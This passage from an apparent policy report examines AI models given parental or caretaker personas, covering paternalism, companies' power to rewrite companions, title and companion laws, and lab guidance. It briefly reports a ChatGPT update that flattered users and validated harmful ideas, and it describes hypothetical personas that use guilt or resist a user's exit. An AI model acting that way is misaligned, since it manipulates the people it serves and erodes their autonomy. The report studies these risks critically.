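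The child never called itself anyone's mother or told people when to drink. It also never had to decide what was good for anyone, because Balogh had defined harm in advance as a missed request or poisoned water. Real carers spend much of their time deciding this, and people disagree about the answer.

Hinton's remark that you can't fire your mother is about power, which is separate from motive and persona. A caring system that nobody can dismiss could do great harm if it were wrong about what people need. A developer could therefore accept Hinton's case for a caring motive and still build a system that users can overrule.

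### Three objections to the mother model

The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran, who reports his argument, adds that a machine can at best simulate caring, which doesn't guarantee how it will behave when its incentives change. A post excerpted in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with Thagard but treats the missing biochemistry as only part of the problem. It also objects that simulated emotion is "strategic".

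One reply is that safety requires reliable behaviour, whatever the machine feels. Balogh's results give this some support. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, and as long as the veto stayed in place, a bigger reward for the child's own task could not override it. When care only scaled down the value of harmful actions, a large enough reward could override it. But the test world was tiny, and the guarantee depends on protecting the veto and the learning process from tampering. Balogh has no general result on whether a system that could remove its own care would keep it, the question that seems to trouble Hinton too.

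The biological objection also does little to limit a persona's influence. Winkle and colleagues' sympathetic robot got people to exercise more even though many of them doubted it was genuine. If Thagard is right, people may respond to a carer's words even when there is no real concern behind them.

Boran herself objects that the proposal is sexist. She accepts that Hinton may not have meant it that way, but argues that it assumes care is feminine and self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. Harrison Dupré asks in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* whether a maternal instinct exists at all. Hinton could answer part of these objections by saying "caregiver" instead of "mother", because his argument needs only a stronger party that responds to a weaker one.

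But that change would weaken his claim to have found the only model. A son who looks after a mother with dementia is usually more capable than she is, and he can let her preferences guide him. He is arguably a better model for a system that cares for adults, because his mother, unlike a baby, has a long history and settled values. Relying on instinct would also be harder, because families don't assume that every adult child will be a good carer.

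The third objection is that parents decide for their children. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference as Hinton, argued that humans must stay in control from the start, according to Boston Global Forum's *Why AI Needs a Radical Rethink* (2025). Boran reports that she called for AI that preserves "human dignity" and "human agency". Hinton also wants people to flourish, but he doubts that they can stay in control of something much smarter than they are. They disagree partly about whether control is possible. Hinton's plan is meant for a world in which people have lost control, so it is a poor guide to products they can still control.

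### What good care aims at

Another reply to the third objection is that good parents don't keep deciding for their children. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who describes good caregiving as support for the other person's developing agency. On this view, a system that made adults permanently dependent would be a bad parent.

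Rousse builds on a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that people who leave everything to AI may become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Russell worries that people will lose knowledge and skill, but Rousse worries more that they will stop caring about things, because caring takes practice. For example, someone who feels that "something is off" in a friendship may work out what is wrong by struggling to write the friend a letter. If an assistant writes it instead, the friend gets a better letter, but the person who asked for it may never find out what was wrong.

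This criticism applies to obliging assistants as much as to bossy ones. Rousse complains that current systems "cater" to people by giving them whatever they ask for, and cites the writer Brian Christian, who points out that carers often go against someone's immediate wishes for their wider good. Christian's point could justify a lot of interference, because a company could claim that its motherly chatbot nags people for their wider good, and few users could prove otherwise.

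Rousse bases a partial safeguard on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of what people "want to want". A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of that desire, in which case an assistant that helps her resist is serving her own goal. If she is content to smoke, an assistant that pushes her to quit is imposing a goal she doesn't have. The safeguard therefore depends on finding out which is true of her, and the simplest way is to ask her before the craving starts. Rousse's paper presents no experiment, so whether such an assistant would strengthen people's ability to care is unknown.

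### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices, or steering them, for that person's own good, and philosophers have long debated when it is acceptable. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could seize him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, and the man is an adult in full possession of his faculties, Mill thought others should only warn him.

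Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), developed the distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalists interfere only when a choice isn't voluntary enough to count as the person's own, for example because he is misinformed, confused or under pressure, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalists may also override a choice that is informed and voluntary. (Some writers use "soft" for mild methods, such as setting a helpful default, but a mild method can still work against an informed choice.)

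For the man with the tablets, the difference might look like this:

| His situation | What the system does | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| He thinks he has taken tonight's tablets | Points out that the compartment is still full | Giving information |
| He is confused and about to take a second dose | Keeps the dispenser locked until he speaks to a pharmacist | Soft paternalism |
| He knows the risks and would rather not feel drowsy | Makes him feel guilty until he gives in | Hard paternalism |

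In the last case the system only talks, but it is still trying to stop him from acting on a choice he understands. Defenders of hard paternalism reply that people bitterly regret some informed decisions, and that avoiding a stroke is worth one drowsy evening. But then the system, rather than the man himself, would be weighing the stroke against the drowsiness.

Parents can often justify overriding young children because children lack the experience to decide for themselves. Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972) adds that parents are betting that the child will later agree with the restriction. Adults sometimes come to agree with restrictions too. But an AI company could use the prospect of later agreement to excuse anything it does in the meantime, especially if its product also influences what adults come to believe.

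Soft paternalism also gives little support to a parental persona. It justifies intervening in a single decision until the person understands it, whereas a parent has ongoing authority over most of a young child's life. Even when a system is right to intervene, it doesn't need to speak like a parent.

### The best cases for a caretaker role

The strongest case for AI that parents adults is dementia care, because a person with dementia may no longer understand some of the choices she faces. Suppose a woman puts on her coat at three in the morning to collect her children, who are now in their fifties. A calm voice that tells her it is night and suggests sitting down may keep her from harm, and a familiar parental voice might comfort her even more. García thinks some features of elderspeak may help people with severe dementia to act.

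But people usually lose abilities unevenly. The same woman may be unable to manage her money but still competent to refuse a bath. A persona that treats her as a child in everything would take away decisions she can still make. A system that posed as her dead mother would also be deceiving someone who would have trouble discovering it. A family could use the calm voice without the false identity and, if possible, ask her in advance how she would want it to speak.

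The argument for a parental AI in an acute crisis is that there is little time. Someone who finds her husband unconscious needs to hear "Call an ambulance now", because he could die while she discusses her options. A person in a panic may also find it easier to follow one firm instruction than to choose among five suggestions. These reasons justify directive wording for a few minutes, but not orders that continue the next day, and only from a system that can recognise an emergency and bring in human help. A system that often mistakes ordinary sadness for a crisis would also take decisions away from people who only wanted to talk.

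Medication reminders are a less dramatic and probably more common use of caretaker personas. People forget tablets they want to take, and a persistent nurse persona might prevent harm if its reminders are nearly always right. Its defenders can point out that many patients would rather put up with the persona than go back to hospital. But most of the benefit may come from the reminders rather than the persona. A patient may also have a good reason for missing a dose, such as a new side effect, and the persona should make it easy to say so.

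In the remaining case, a competent adult wants someone else to lead. A woman who has spent the day making decisions at work may ask a chatbot to plan her evenings and tell her firmly when to go to bed. If she understands what it is and can stop whenever she likes, forbidding the arrangement for her own good would itself be paternalistic.

### Consenting to be led

A user's consent to a parental persona has to cover the specific kind of guidance the AI gives, though. Agreeing to a strict bedtime isn't agreeing to advice about her marriage, and a parental persona tends to blur the two because people expect a parent to have opinions about everything. Her consent may also become outdated if her reasons for agreeing no longer hold months later, and if she has to ask "Mommy" for permission to stop, the AI has an obvious opportunity to talk her out of it.

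Some adults would want an AI to hold them to an earlier decision even when they object. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sing. Some psychiatric patients make similar "Ulysses contracts", which ask clinicians to override their refusal of treatment in a future episode. A gambler might tell an assistant to keep him off betting sites however much he later begs. The assistant would then be enforcing the gambler's own considered decision, and it could do so without a parental tone.

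An AI that parents an adult is easiest to defend when the arrangement has a narrow purpose and an end date. Mill argued that society should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all future freedom. An adult who asks an AI to run her life permanently gives up much less, but the same worry applies if she can't end the arrangement.

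Odysseus knew the sailors he ordered to keep him tied to the mast, but a user who agrees to obey an AI persona is trusting a character that the company behind it may change at any time.

### A carer that the company can rewrite

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that this power makes companions morally different from friends. The norms of a personal relationship, such as keeping commitments and making amends, presuppose three conditions:

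- What each party contributes comes from that party, within the relationship.
- No outsider can change at will how either of them behaves in it.
- No outsider can replace one of them while the relationship apparently carries on.

An AI companion fails all three. Its provider designs its personality and can rewrite it or put a different model behind the same name. Besides Replika, Lange cites an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and validate harmful ideas. OpenAI reversed the update within days.

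Lange concludes that it is *pro tanto* wrong to design a product that invites the expectations of a personal relationship while the provider keeps this power, meaning that there is a serious moral reason against it, which other reasons can outweigh. That reason applies even if no particular update does harm, because the product encourages people to rely on something its structure can't support.

Suppose a motherly version of Clara says, "I'll always look after you." Clara can't bind the pharmacy chain, so nobody has made a commitment. The man may tell her things he hasn't told his daughter, and the company will decide what happens to that information. If an update then makes Clara cold, he can complain to her, but she didn't make the change and can't make amends for it. If the company apologized, it would be treating him as a customer rather than as someone it had a relationship with.

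Earp and colleagues' comparison with a nanny suggests that outside control can be acceptable. Lange replies that parents control a nanny's duties but not her character. If they dislike her temperament, they have to hire someone else, and the child will notice that a different person has arrived.

Companies might also point out that users know they are talking to a product. Lange answers with the example of a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust and then points to a disclaimer in the contract. Most people would think the adviser still owed the client something. This reply is persuasive for an app designed to create attachment, but less so for a plain medication reminder. A nurse persona invites fewer personal expectations than a parent persona, so Lange's argument is stronger against the parent persona.

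The power to revise a persona is also useful. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT more flattering and then to repair the damage. If a chatbot nurse starts giving the wrong dose, its users will want the company to correct it quickly. A companion running on the user's own computer, under the user's control, would avoid the objection, as Lange notes, but it might also miss a safety fix.

Lange's remedies therefore limit the power without removing it. Providers should not let a companion make promises that the provider won't honor. They should give notice of changes to its personality, submit updates that affect established relationships to independent review, and help users move to another service when one closes. Lange applies a weaker version of the argument to general-purpose assistants. If a provider can foresee that some users will treat its assistant as a companion, it should either discourage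 them from doing so or accept the duties that follow. Users who call Claude "Mommy" seem to be a clear example.

Hinton's slogan therefore doesn't fit today's products. Unlike a human mother, an AI mother can be replaced overnight by a company, without asking the person who depends on it.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about a much larger transfer of decisions. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions, who said some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn decisions over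 to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, and wrote that no gain in speed or safety could justify giving up self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

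Axios stood by its report and said it had covered Anthropic's response at length. A photo caption in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) says that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks on the topic, though Castro reports that Amodei pointed to earlier essays and interviews calling for democratic oversight. His remarks about life-critical cases are compatible with his reply if he meant particular tasks. They don't establish what his employees believe, and readers can't check Axios's unnamed sources.

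Rival executives had already defended human control without naming Anthropic. Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they used slogans about human agency "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. All these companies compete for customers and political support, so their leaders have reasons beyond philosophy to present themselves as defenders of human choice.

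Their dispute was about society, and Amodei's distinction doesn't settle what an AI system may do in one person's life. A parental assistant that decided when a woman slept, what she ate and whom she saw would do more than finish a task, though it wouldn't govern a country. She could hand over these decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, without ever being asked whether she wanted the assistant to run her life.

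## Laws and company rules on the roles AI may take

Few rules address AI assistants that gradually take over an adult's decisions. American states restrict the use of professional titles such as "registered nurse", and China restricts services built on emotional relationships. Anthropic and OpenAI publish guidance on how their models should treat people, which comes closer to addressing parental behaviour but is voluntary. None of these rules prohibits a company from offering a competent adult an AI with a parental persona.

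### The word "nurse" in Oregon

Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 2748* (2025) is a one-page Act. It forbids any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, to use eight nursing titles or their abbreviations:

- Advanced Practice Registered Nurse (APRN)
- Certified registered nurse anesthetist (CRNA)
- Clinical nurse specialist (CNS)
- Licensed practical nurse (LPN)
- Registered nurse (RN)
- Nurse practitioner (NP)
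- Certified medication aide (CMA)
- Certified nursing assistant (CNA)

Oregon's list of banned titles doesn't include the bare word "nurse", although press accounts suggest otherwise. For example, Werner (2025), in *Oregon Becomes First State to Ban AI from Using “Nurse” Title*, reported that the ban covered "nurse" as well as the longer titles. That was true of the original bill, which Southwick (2025), in *Ensuring that AI tools aren’t called ‘nurse’*, had described correctly in April. On 27 May the Senate replaced "the title 'nurse' or other similar titles" with the list. The mistake is easy to make because the Oregon Legislature printed a summary above the amended bill that still read that a nonhuman entity "may not call itself a nurse or similar title".

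According to a staff summary from the Oregon Legislature, the amendment limited the ban to titles held by licensed professionals. The state's nursing board issues five kinds of licence and two certificates. The list of banned titles consists of those seven plus APRN, the umbrella title for three of them. "Nurse" alone is not one of these credentials.

Under this Act, the pharmacy chain could keep "Nurse Clara" but not "Clara, RN". Many customers would probably see little difference, since they expect anyone called a nurse to have a licence. The Act became part of Oregon's existing nursing statutes, which separately limit how unlicensed people may present themselves, so the chain's lawyers might still advise against "Nurse Clara".

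It is also unclear how the Act would be enforced. It forbids the nonhuman entity, rather than the company that runs it, to use the titles, and it contains no penalty of its own. Since a chatbot can't be fined, the company would presumably be held responsible for a breach.

### Broader title laws

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, avoids that problem by applying to whoever develops or deploys the system. It extends the state's existing restrictions on health-care titles to an AI product's advertising and to what it does in use, which would include Clara's lines. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. "Nurse Clara" is therefore riskier in California than in Oregon, particularly if the persona's lines mention "my patients" or "my years on the ward".

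Nevada's AB 406, a mental health law passed in 2025, bars companies from presenting an AI system, or an avatar within it, as a therapist, counsellor or psychiatrist. This would cover some of the coaching and counselling roles that a caretaker app might use.

These laws prevent false claims to a qualification. Experimental results differ on how much a professional title raises trust in an AI system. Even if titles matter little to most people, a false one can do harm when someone relies on an AI "registered nurse" instead of calling a real nurse.

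No state licenses parents, so laws on professional titles don't apply to a persona called "Mum". These laws could even make such personas slightly more attractive to companies, because a firm that has to drop "nurse" still wants its product to sound caring. If the firm switched to a family name, it would be making a claim to affection, which customers can't check the way they can check a claim to expertise.

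### China's ban on virtual relatives

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued measures on "human-like interaction services" in April 2026, effective 15 July. The measures cover AI that imitates a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

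In Article 13 of an earlier draft, the Cyberspace Administration, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), proposed banning services that simulate an elderly user's relatives or "specific related persons". The final measures dropped this ban and forbid virtual relatives and virtual partners only for minors. The full text is available in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and 钟's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026), an article from the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, summarise the measures in the same way.

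Other changes between the two versions also affect adults.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any emotional interaction with a human-like system | Only continuing emotional interaction |
| Simulated relatives | Banned for elderly users | Banned for minors |
| Emergency contacts | Required for minors and elderly users | Part of registration for users generally |
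| Help for elderly users | A route to psychological or emergency help | Guidance on healthy use, prominent risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help |
| False promises | Banned if they seriously affect users' behaviour | No specific ban |
| Manipulation | Banned if it leads users to unreasonable decisions | Banned if it leads users to unreasonable decisions and harms their lawful rights or interests |

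The draft ban might not have covered an invented "Mum" who resembles nobody in the user's family. It referred to simulating the user's own relatives, which most naturally means imitating real people, such as a son or a late husband. The final ban for minors refers to "virtual relatives", which clearly includes invented ones.

The agencies' reason for dropping the ban on simulated relatives for older users is unknown. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the final version as easier for industry in general but stricter about children. Both versions encourage companies to develop companionship for the elderly, and the ban would have ruled out some of the products that lonely people are most likely to want. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), China has 323 million people aged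 60 and over, and more than half of the elderly are empty-nesters.

There are reasonable arguments for and against the ban. A chatbot that sounds like a woman's son could persuade her to send it money, and if she has dementia, she may believe it is him. But age is a poor test of whether someone understands the arrangement. The ban would also have applied to a healthy retired teacher who knows what she is talking to, and it would not have protected a confused man of 50.

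### What the Chinese measures forbid for adults

Adults still get some protection. Providers may not aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. They must tell users that they are dealing with AI, warn those who show signs of excessive dependence, and remind all users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. They must also let users leave easily and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. A motherly chatbot that answers "goodbye" with "And who said you could go?" would probably break that last rule.

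Article 8 contains the measure most relevant to a parental persona. It concerns excessive catering to users, emotional dependence or addiction, and damage to their real relationships, but translators disagree on how these elements combine. In City-Yuwa's translation, a service breaks the rule if its catering causes both dependence and damaged relationships, while in Just Security's description either is enough. If a widow relied on a chatbot mother for every decision but still saw her friends each week, the service might be legal on City-Yuwa's reading and illegal on Just Security's.

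"Catering" also poorly describes a strict parental persona. The drafters seem to have had in mind a companion that flatters its users and agrees with everything, whereas a parental persona may scold them. A regulator could instead use the ban on services that aim to control users' psychology, but would have to show that the provider intended that control.

The rule on manipulation has a similar limit. It applies when a provider uses emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights or interests. If Clara made the man feel guilty until he took his blood-pressure tablets, a regulator might well consider his decision reasonable, even though it went against his own informed choice. The rule could therefore allow hard paternalism, as long as the persona pushes people towards things that most officials would approve of.

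The measures require providers to act as caretakers in an emergency. If a user is clearly threatening suicide or facing a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The duty has no exemption for competent adults. If a man is about to put his savings into a doubtful investment, the provider of his companion app could contact his daughter, whether or not he welcomes it.

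The measures partly address Lange's worry about companies rewriting a companion. Providers must announce a service's closure in advance if they can, and must carry out a safety assessment when new technology changes the service significantly. But no article specifically requires them to warn users about a new personality. The draft banned false promises, which might have stopped Clara from saying "I'll always look after you". That ban was removed, so such a promise now falls under the more general rules.

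*从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), a commentary in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报), describes the measures as a move from regulating content to regulating relationships. It argues that messages can be acceptable individually but together amount to emotional manipulation. The same could be true of a parental persona's instructions, and a regulator who checked them one by one would miss it.

### How companies in China responded

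Fines for serious cases usually range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) where someone's life or health has been harmed. These are small sums for a large company, and the authorities' power to suspend its service matters far more.

The largest companies went beyond what the measures require for adults. Doubao and Qwen, the two biggest consumer AI apps in China, announced in early July that they would shut down user-built personas around the day the measures took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so on 30 June. Just Security puts Doubao's monthly users at roughly 345 million and Qwen's at around 166 million, though only some of them would have built personas. Doubao and Qwen both kept their general assistants.

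Some users lost companions they had talked to for two years, or personas modelled on dead relatives, with about ten days' notice. A rule meant to protect people from emotional dependence therefore distressed some who were already dependent. The companies might have avoided this by giving people more time, or by keeping existing personas and adding the required warnings. But they may have judged that "continuing emotional interaction" was too vague to risk keeping the personas.

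ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed its users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, where people chat with personas. Maoxiang's mode for minors keeps only four personas: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a homework helper and a tutor in classical Chinese. Three of these are teachers or tutors, whom children normally expect to obey. The company has removed roles that suggest intimacy, which fits the measures' concern with attachment. This would help less if the concern were deference, because the remaining roles suggest authority.

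Yao Rong, a professor of education at East China Normal University, told 钟 that pop-up reminders and a mode for minors don't prove that a platform has met its duty, because the product may still be designed to keep people talking. He was discussing children, but the same is true of adults. Winkle and colleagues' experiment with a sympathetic robot suggests that reminding users that Clara is a machine might not make her less influential.

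More detailed rules may follow. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) quotes Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, who wants regulators to refine their supervision and write supporting standards. Those standards could define how much dependence is "excessive".

### Companion laws in the United States and Europe

American laws on AI companions focus on disclosure, suicide and children. California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires operators to tell users that a companion is AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have procedures for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The law also requires break reminders every three hours, but only for known minors. New York has similar rules on disclosure and crisis referrals.

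Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, which take effect in January 2027, go further for minors. They restrict manipulative techniques such as reward loops and messages in which a chatbot pretends to feel abandoned. A parental persona could easily use the second technique, for example by telling a user that she is "leaving Mummy all alone". The laws would bar a company from doing this to minors, but the restriction doesn't cover adults.

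Just Security argues that the United States should regulate emotional dependence at every age, preferably at the federal level. Supporters can point out that no American statute prohibits making adults dependent. Opponents can reply that nobody has a reliable test for when comfort becomes dependence, and that adults are free to depend on pets, priests and television. They can also cite the shutdowns in China to argue that companies facing a vague rule may remove products that many people used without harm.

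The European Union's AI Act bans AI practices that use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability, to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban would clearly cover an app that posed as a confused woman's daughter to empty her bank account, but not a chatbot that plays a bossy mother and nags a healthy man about vegetables, because the nagging is unlikely to harm him significantly.

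### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

A lab's guidance can affect a persona more directly than a law, because the lab trains its model to follow the guidance. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model.

Anthropic wants Claude to care about people's long-term well-being as well as their immediate wishes, but it considers paternalism and moralising disrespectful. When a legal activity endangers only the person who chooses it, Claude should generally lean towards respecting the choice. So if the man understands the risks and refuses his tablets, a Clara built on Claude could express concern and suggest talking to a pharmacist, but should then accept his decision.

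Anthropic's test for reliance is whether the person would "endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. But someone who depends on Claude for emotional support may also need other support, and Claude should show that it cares about that. The test allows a good deal of willing dependence, much like the "autonomous reliance" that Bradshaw and colleagues described in aged care. It is difficult to apply because Claude usually has to guess what a person would endorse, and a model that tends to please users may guess whatever the person wants to hear.

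Operators can give Claude another name and personality, so the constitution doesn't rule out "Nurse Clara" or even "Mum". But operators can't have the persona deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or use false urgency, threats or emotional exploitation against a user's interests. Anthropic also wants Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. By that standard, guilt would be the wrong way to get the man to take his tablets, even if they were good for him. The standard is stricter than China's rule on manipulation, which depends partly on whether the resulting decision is reasonable.

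A company's published principles don't guarantee that its AI will follow them. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations from the month before Anthropic published the constitution and found that Claude sometimes accepted titles such as "goddess" and "mother". Repeating the study with later conversations could show whether that has become rarer.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, which it sets out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care.

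Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes paying attention to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. This idea of care is closer to a professional's than a parent's, and it gives a model no authority over the people it cares for.

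OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, but this could conflict with its value of agency when an adult asks a model to act as a parent. The woman who wants a chatbot to order her to bed has made her intention clear, so a faithful model would give the order. But orders might weaken her ability to decide for herself, which agency is supposed to strengthen. Anthropic's test would mostly depend on whether she would endorse the arrangement after thinking about it, while OpenAI's values suggest also asking how it affects her abilities. Models from both companies could plausibly agree to her request and check now and then that she still wants it.

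The revision to the Model Spec adds a default on supporting human agency. Developers or users can usually change defaults within OpenAI's limits, so a pharmacy chain might be able to make Clara firmer than ChatGPT, though it could not have her deceive customers. The revision also directs models to use conversations and memories as evidence of what people intend. That could help a model detect that an arrangement about a woman's bedtime has gradually extended to her meals and friendships, but it could also lead the model to treat an old request for strictness as permission to continue.

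OpenAI had added guidance earlier, in October 2025, against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the revision probably hasn't changed OpenAI's position on reliance much. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to guide a model through difficult cases. A competent adult's request to be parented is a difficult case because her intention, agency and well-being may each support a different reply.

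### Other companies' persona rules

Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app have mainly concerned harmful content, such as dangerous instructions and harassment. Such rules cover what a persona says, not whether it speaks as a friend or a father.

Companies that offer companion characters have tended to restrict access by age instead of limiting the characters' roles. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and Meta announced in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters. Like the American state laws, these decisions rest on the assumption that adults can look after themselves. The assumption is defensible for most adults, but it gives companies no reason to treat a persona that gives users orders differently from a cheerful aunt character.

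### A parental persona for a competent adult

Suppose a company offers the man with the tablets, who is fully competent, four versions of Clara. This table's entries for China and lab guidance are interpretations, since neither regulators nor labs have ruled on these examples.

| Version | Oregon's HB 2748 | California's AB 489 | China's measures | Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
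| "Clara, RN", who only gives reminders | Banned | Banned | Probably outside their scope | Conflicts with honesty |
| "Nurse Clara", who only gives reminders | Allowed | Risky | Probably outside their scope | Probably allowed if she admits to being AI |
| "Mum", who chats every night but leaves decisions to him | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with the required reminders and an easy exit | Probably allowed |
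| "Mum", who uses guilt and discourages him from seeing friends | Allowed | Allowed | Probably banned | Conflicts with both |

The title laws restrict the first version most and don't cover the last, which is the most likely to harm his autonomy. They were written to protect professional credentials, so this gap isn't a flaw, but it means a company could comply with all of them and still sell a domineering product.

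Lab guidance covers the possessive mother persona best, but only if the company uses a lab's model and the model follows its training. A company can instead run an openly available model on its own computers and train it to act as a possessive mother. In the United States, it would then have to disclose that she is an AI where state law requires it and keep her from encouraging suicide. A customer who complained that she had taken over his life would have to rely on general consumer-protection or injury law, and a court would first ask what he had lost.

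The rules are weakest when the user creates the role. If a user tells a general assistant to call him "son" and decide what he eats, no company has advertised the assistant as a parent or chosen a title for it, so the American title laws don't apply. China's measures exempt ordinary assistants unless the interaction becomes emotional and continuing, but they don't specify when that happens. Whether the assistant accepts the role depends almost entirely on how its developer has trained it.

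## How a lab could decide which roles to allow

Existing rules don't restrict most parental personas, so the lab that trains the model usually decides whether to allow them. Four published proposals each address part of this decision, but none gives a lab a procedure for approving or refusing a role.

### What the proposals cover

*The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) sets a minimum standard for relationships between people and AI assistants. An assistant shouldn't violate four values taken from the ethics of human relationships: benefit, autonomy, care, and flourishing (room to become the person one wants to be). Within those limits, users can decide what sort of relationship they want, if any.

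Manzini and colleagues treat care as mainly the developer's duty. They imagine a visually impaired person who doesn't register for a programme to help her get around the city, because her assistant already does it. If the company then drops the feature, she has neither. They conclude that developers should protect users from harm when a service ends, and should stay out of areas where they lack the competence to meet people's needs. The man with the tablets could end up in the same position if he stopped his pharmacist's weekly phone call because he had Nurse Clara, and Nurse Clara was then withdrawn.

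Earp and colleagues advise providers to say which roles a system is meant to fill and which to avoid, and to have the system repeat its limits when a user pushes past them. A system could have one main role and a few restricted secondary roles, like a tutor that can comfort a student without becoming a friend. This is harder with a general assistant, which the same person may treat as a secretary, a coach and a confidant in one afternoon.

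In *Combodied Agents* (2026), Ding, Wang and colleagues accept that one agent may play several roles but argue that every change of role must be explicit. For example, a scheduling tool shouldn't silently become a behavioural coach, and a carer shouldn't silently become a surveillance system.

Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, asked what older people themselves might want. They showed storyboards about a household "bot" to 34 people in the United States: 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy, nine older adults with memory problems, and the relatives who cared for those nine. Healthy participants mostly wanted the bot to stay in the background and follow instructions. Those with memory problems wanted it to take a more active part and speak up for them when they no longer could. The researchers suggest that an agent may need to move from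 tool to coach to advocate as its user's needs change.

Unlike a parent, who presses a judgment on a person, an advocate presses the person's wishes on others. But the evidence for this progression is thin. Participants reacted to drawings, seven of the 16 "healthy" ones reported memory problems, and only one person had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. The researchers compared different people at one time, so they didn't see anyone's wishes change.

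Chang and colleagues also suggest that people adopt an agent early, for errands and appointments, so that it already knows them if their memory fails. Their healthy participants resisted adopting anything that looked like an aid for decline. An agent that avoided that resistance by starting as a calendar and gradually becoming a carer would be making the silent change that Ding and colleagues warn against. One participant with memory problems suggested a better approach, which was to settle the agent's powers while she was still mentally capable, as people do with a will. The agent could then announce the change when it happened.

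### Five questions to ask about a role

Together, the proposals suggest five questions:

1. Does the task need hierarchy, or only care?
2. Can the system meet the duties the role implies?
3. Can the user question it, leave it and change its role?
4. Who gains when the user complies?
5. Is the user's capacity reduced?

The questions address concerns raised in the proposals, but the order and the practical tests below are this report's own synthesis. The question about hierarchy comes first because a lab that finds hierarchy unnecessary can remove the persona's authority and avoid many of the later problems. Capacity comes last because it varies between users, and reduced capacity can change the answers to the other questions.

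A lab can test whether a role needs hierarchy by asking whether the task would fail if the user could say no. A self-driving car may have to brake without waiting for its passenger to agree, but a reminder works even if the user is free to ignore it. When a task does need authority, that authority should cover only the task. Earp and colleagues give the example of a military commander, who can give a soldier orders on the battlefield but can't tell her how much time to spend on video games when she is off duty.

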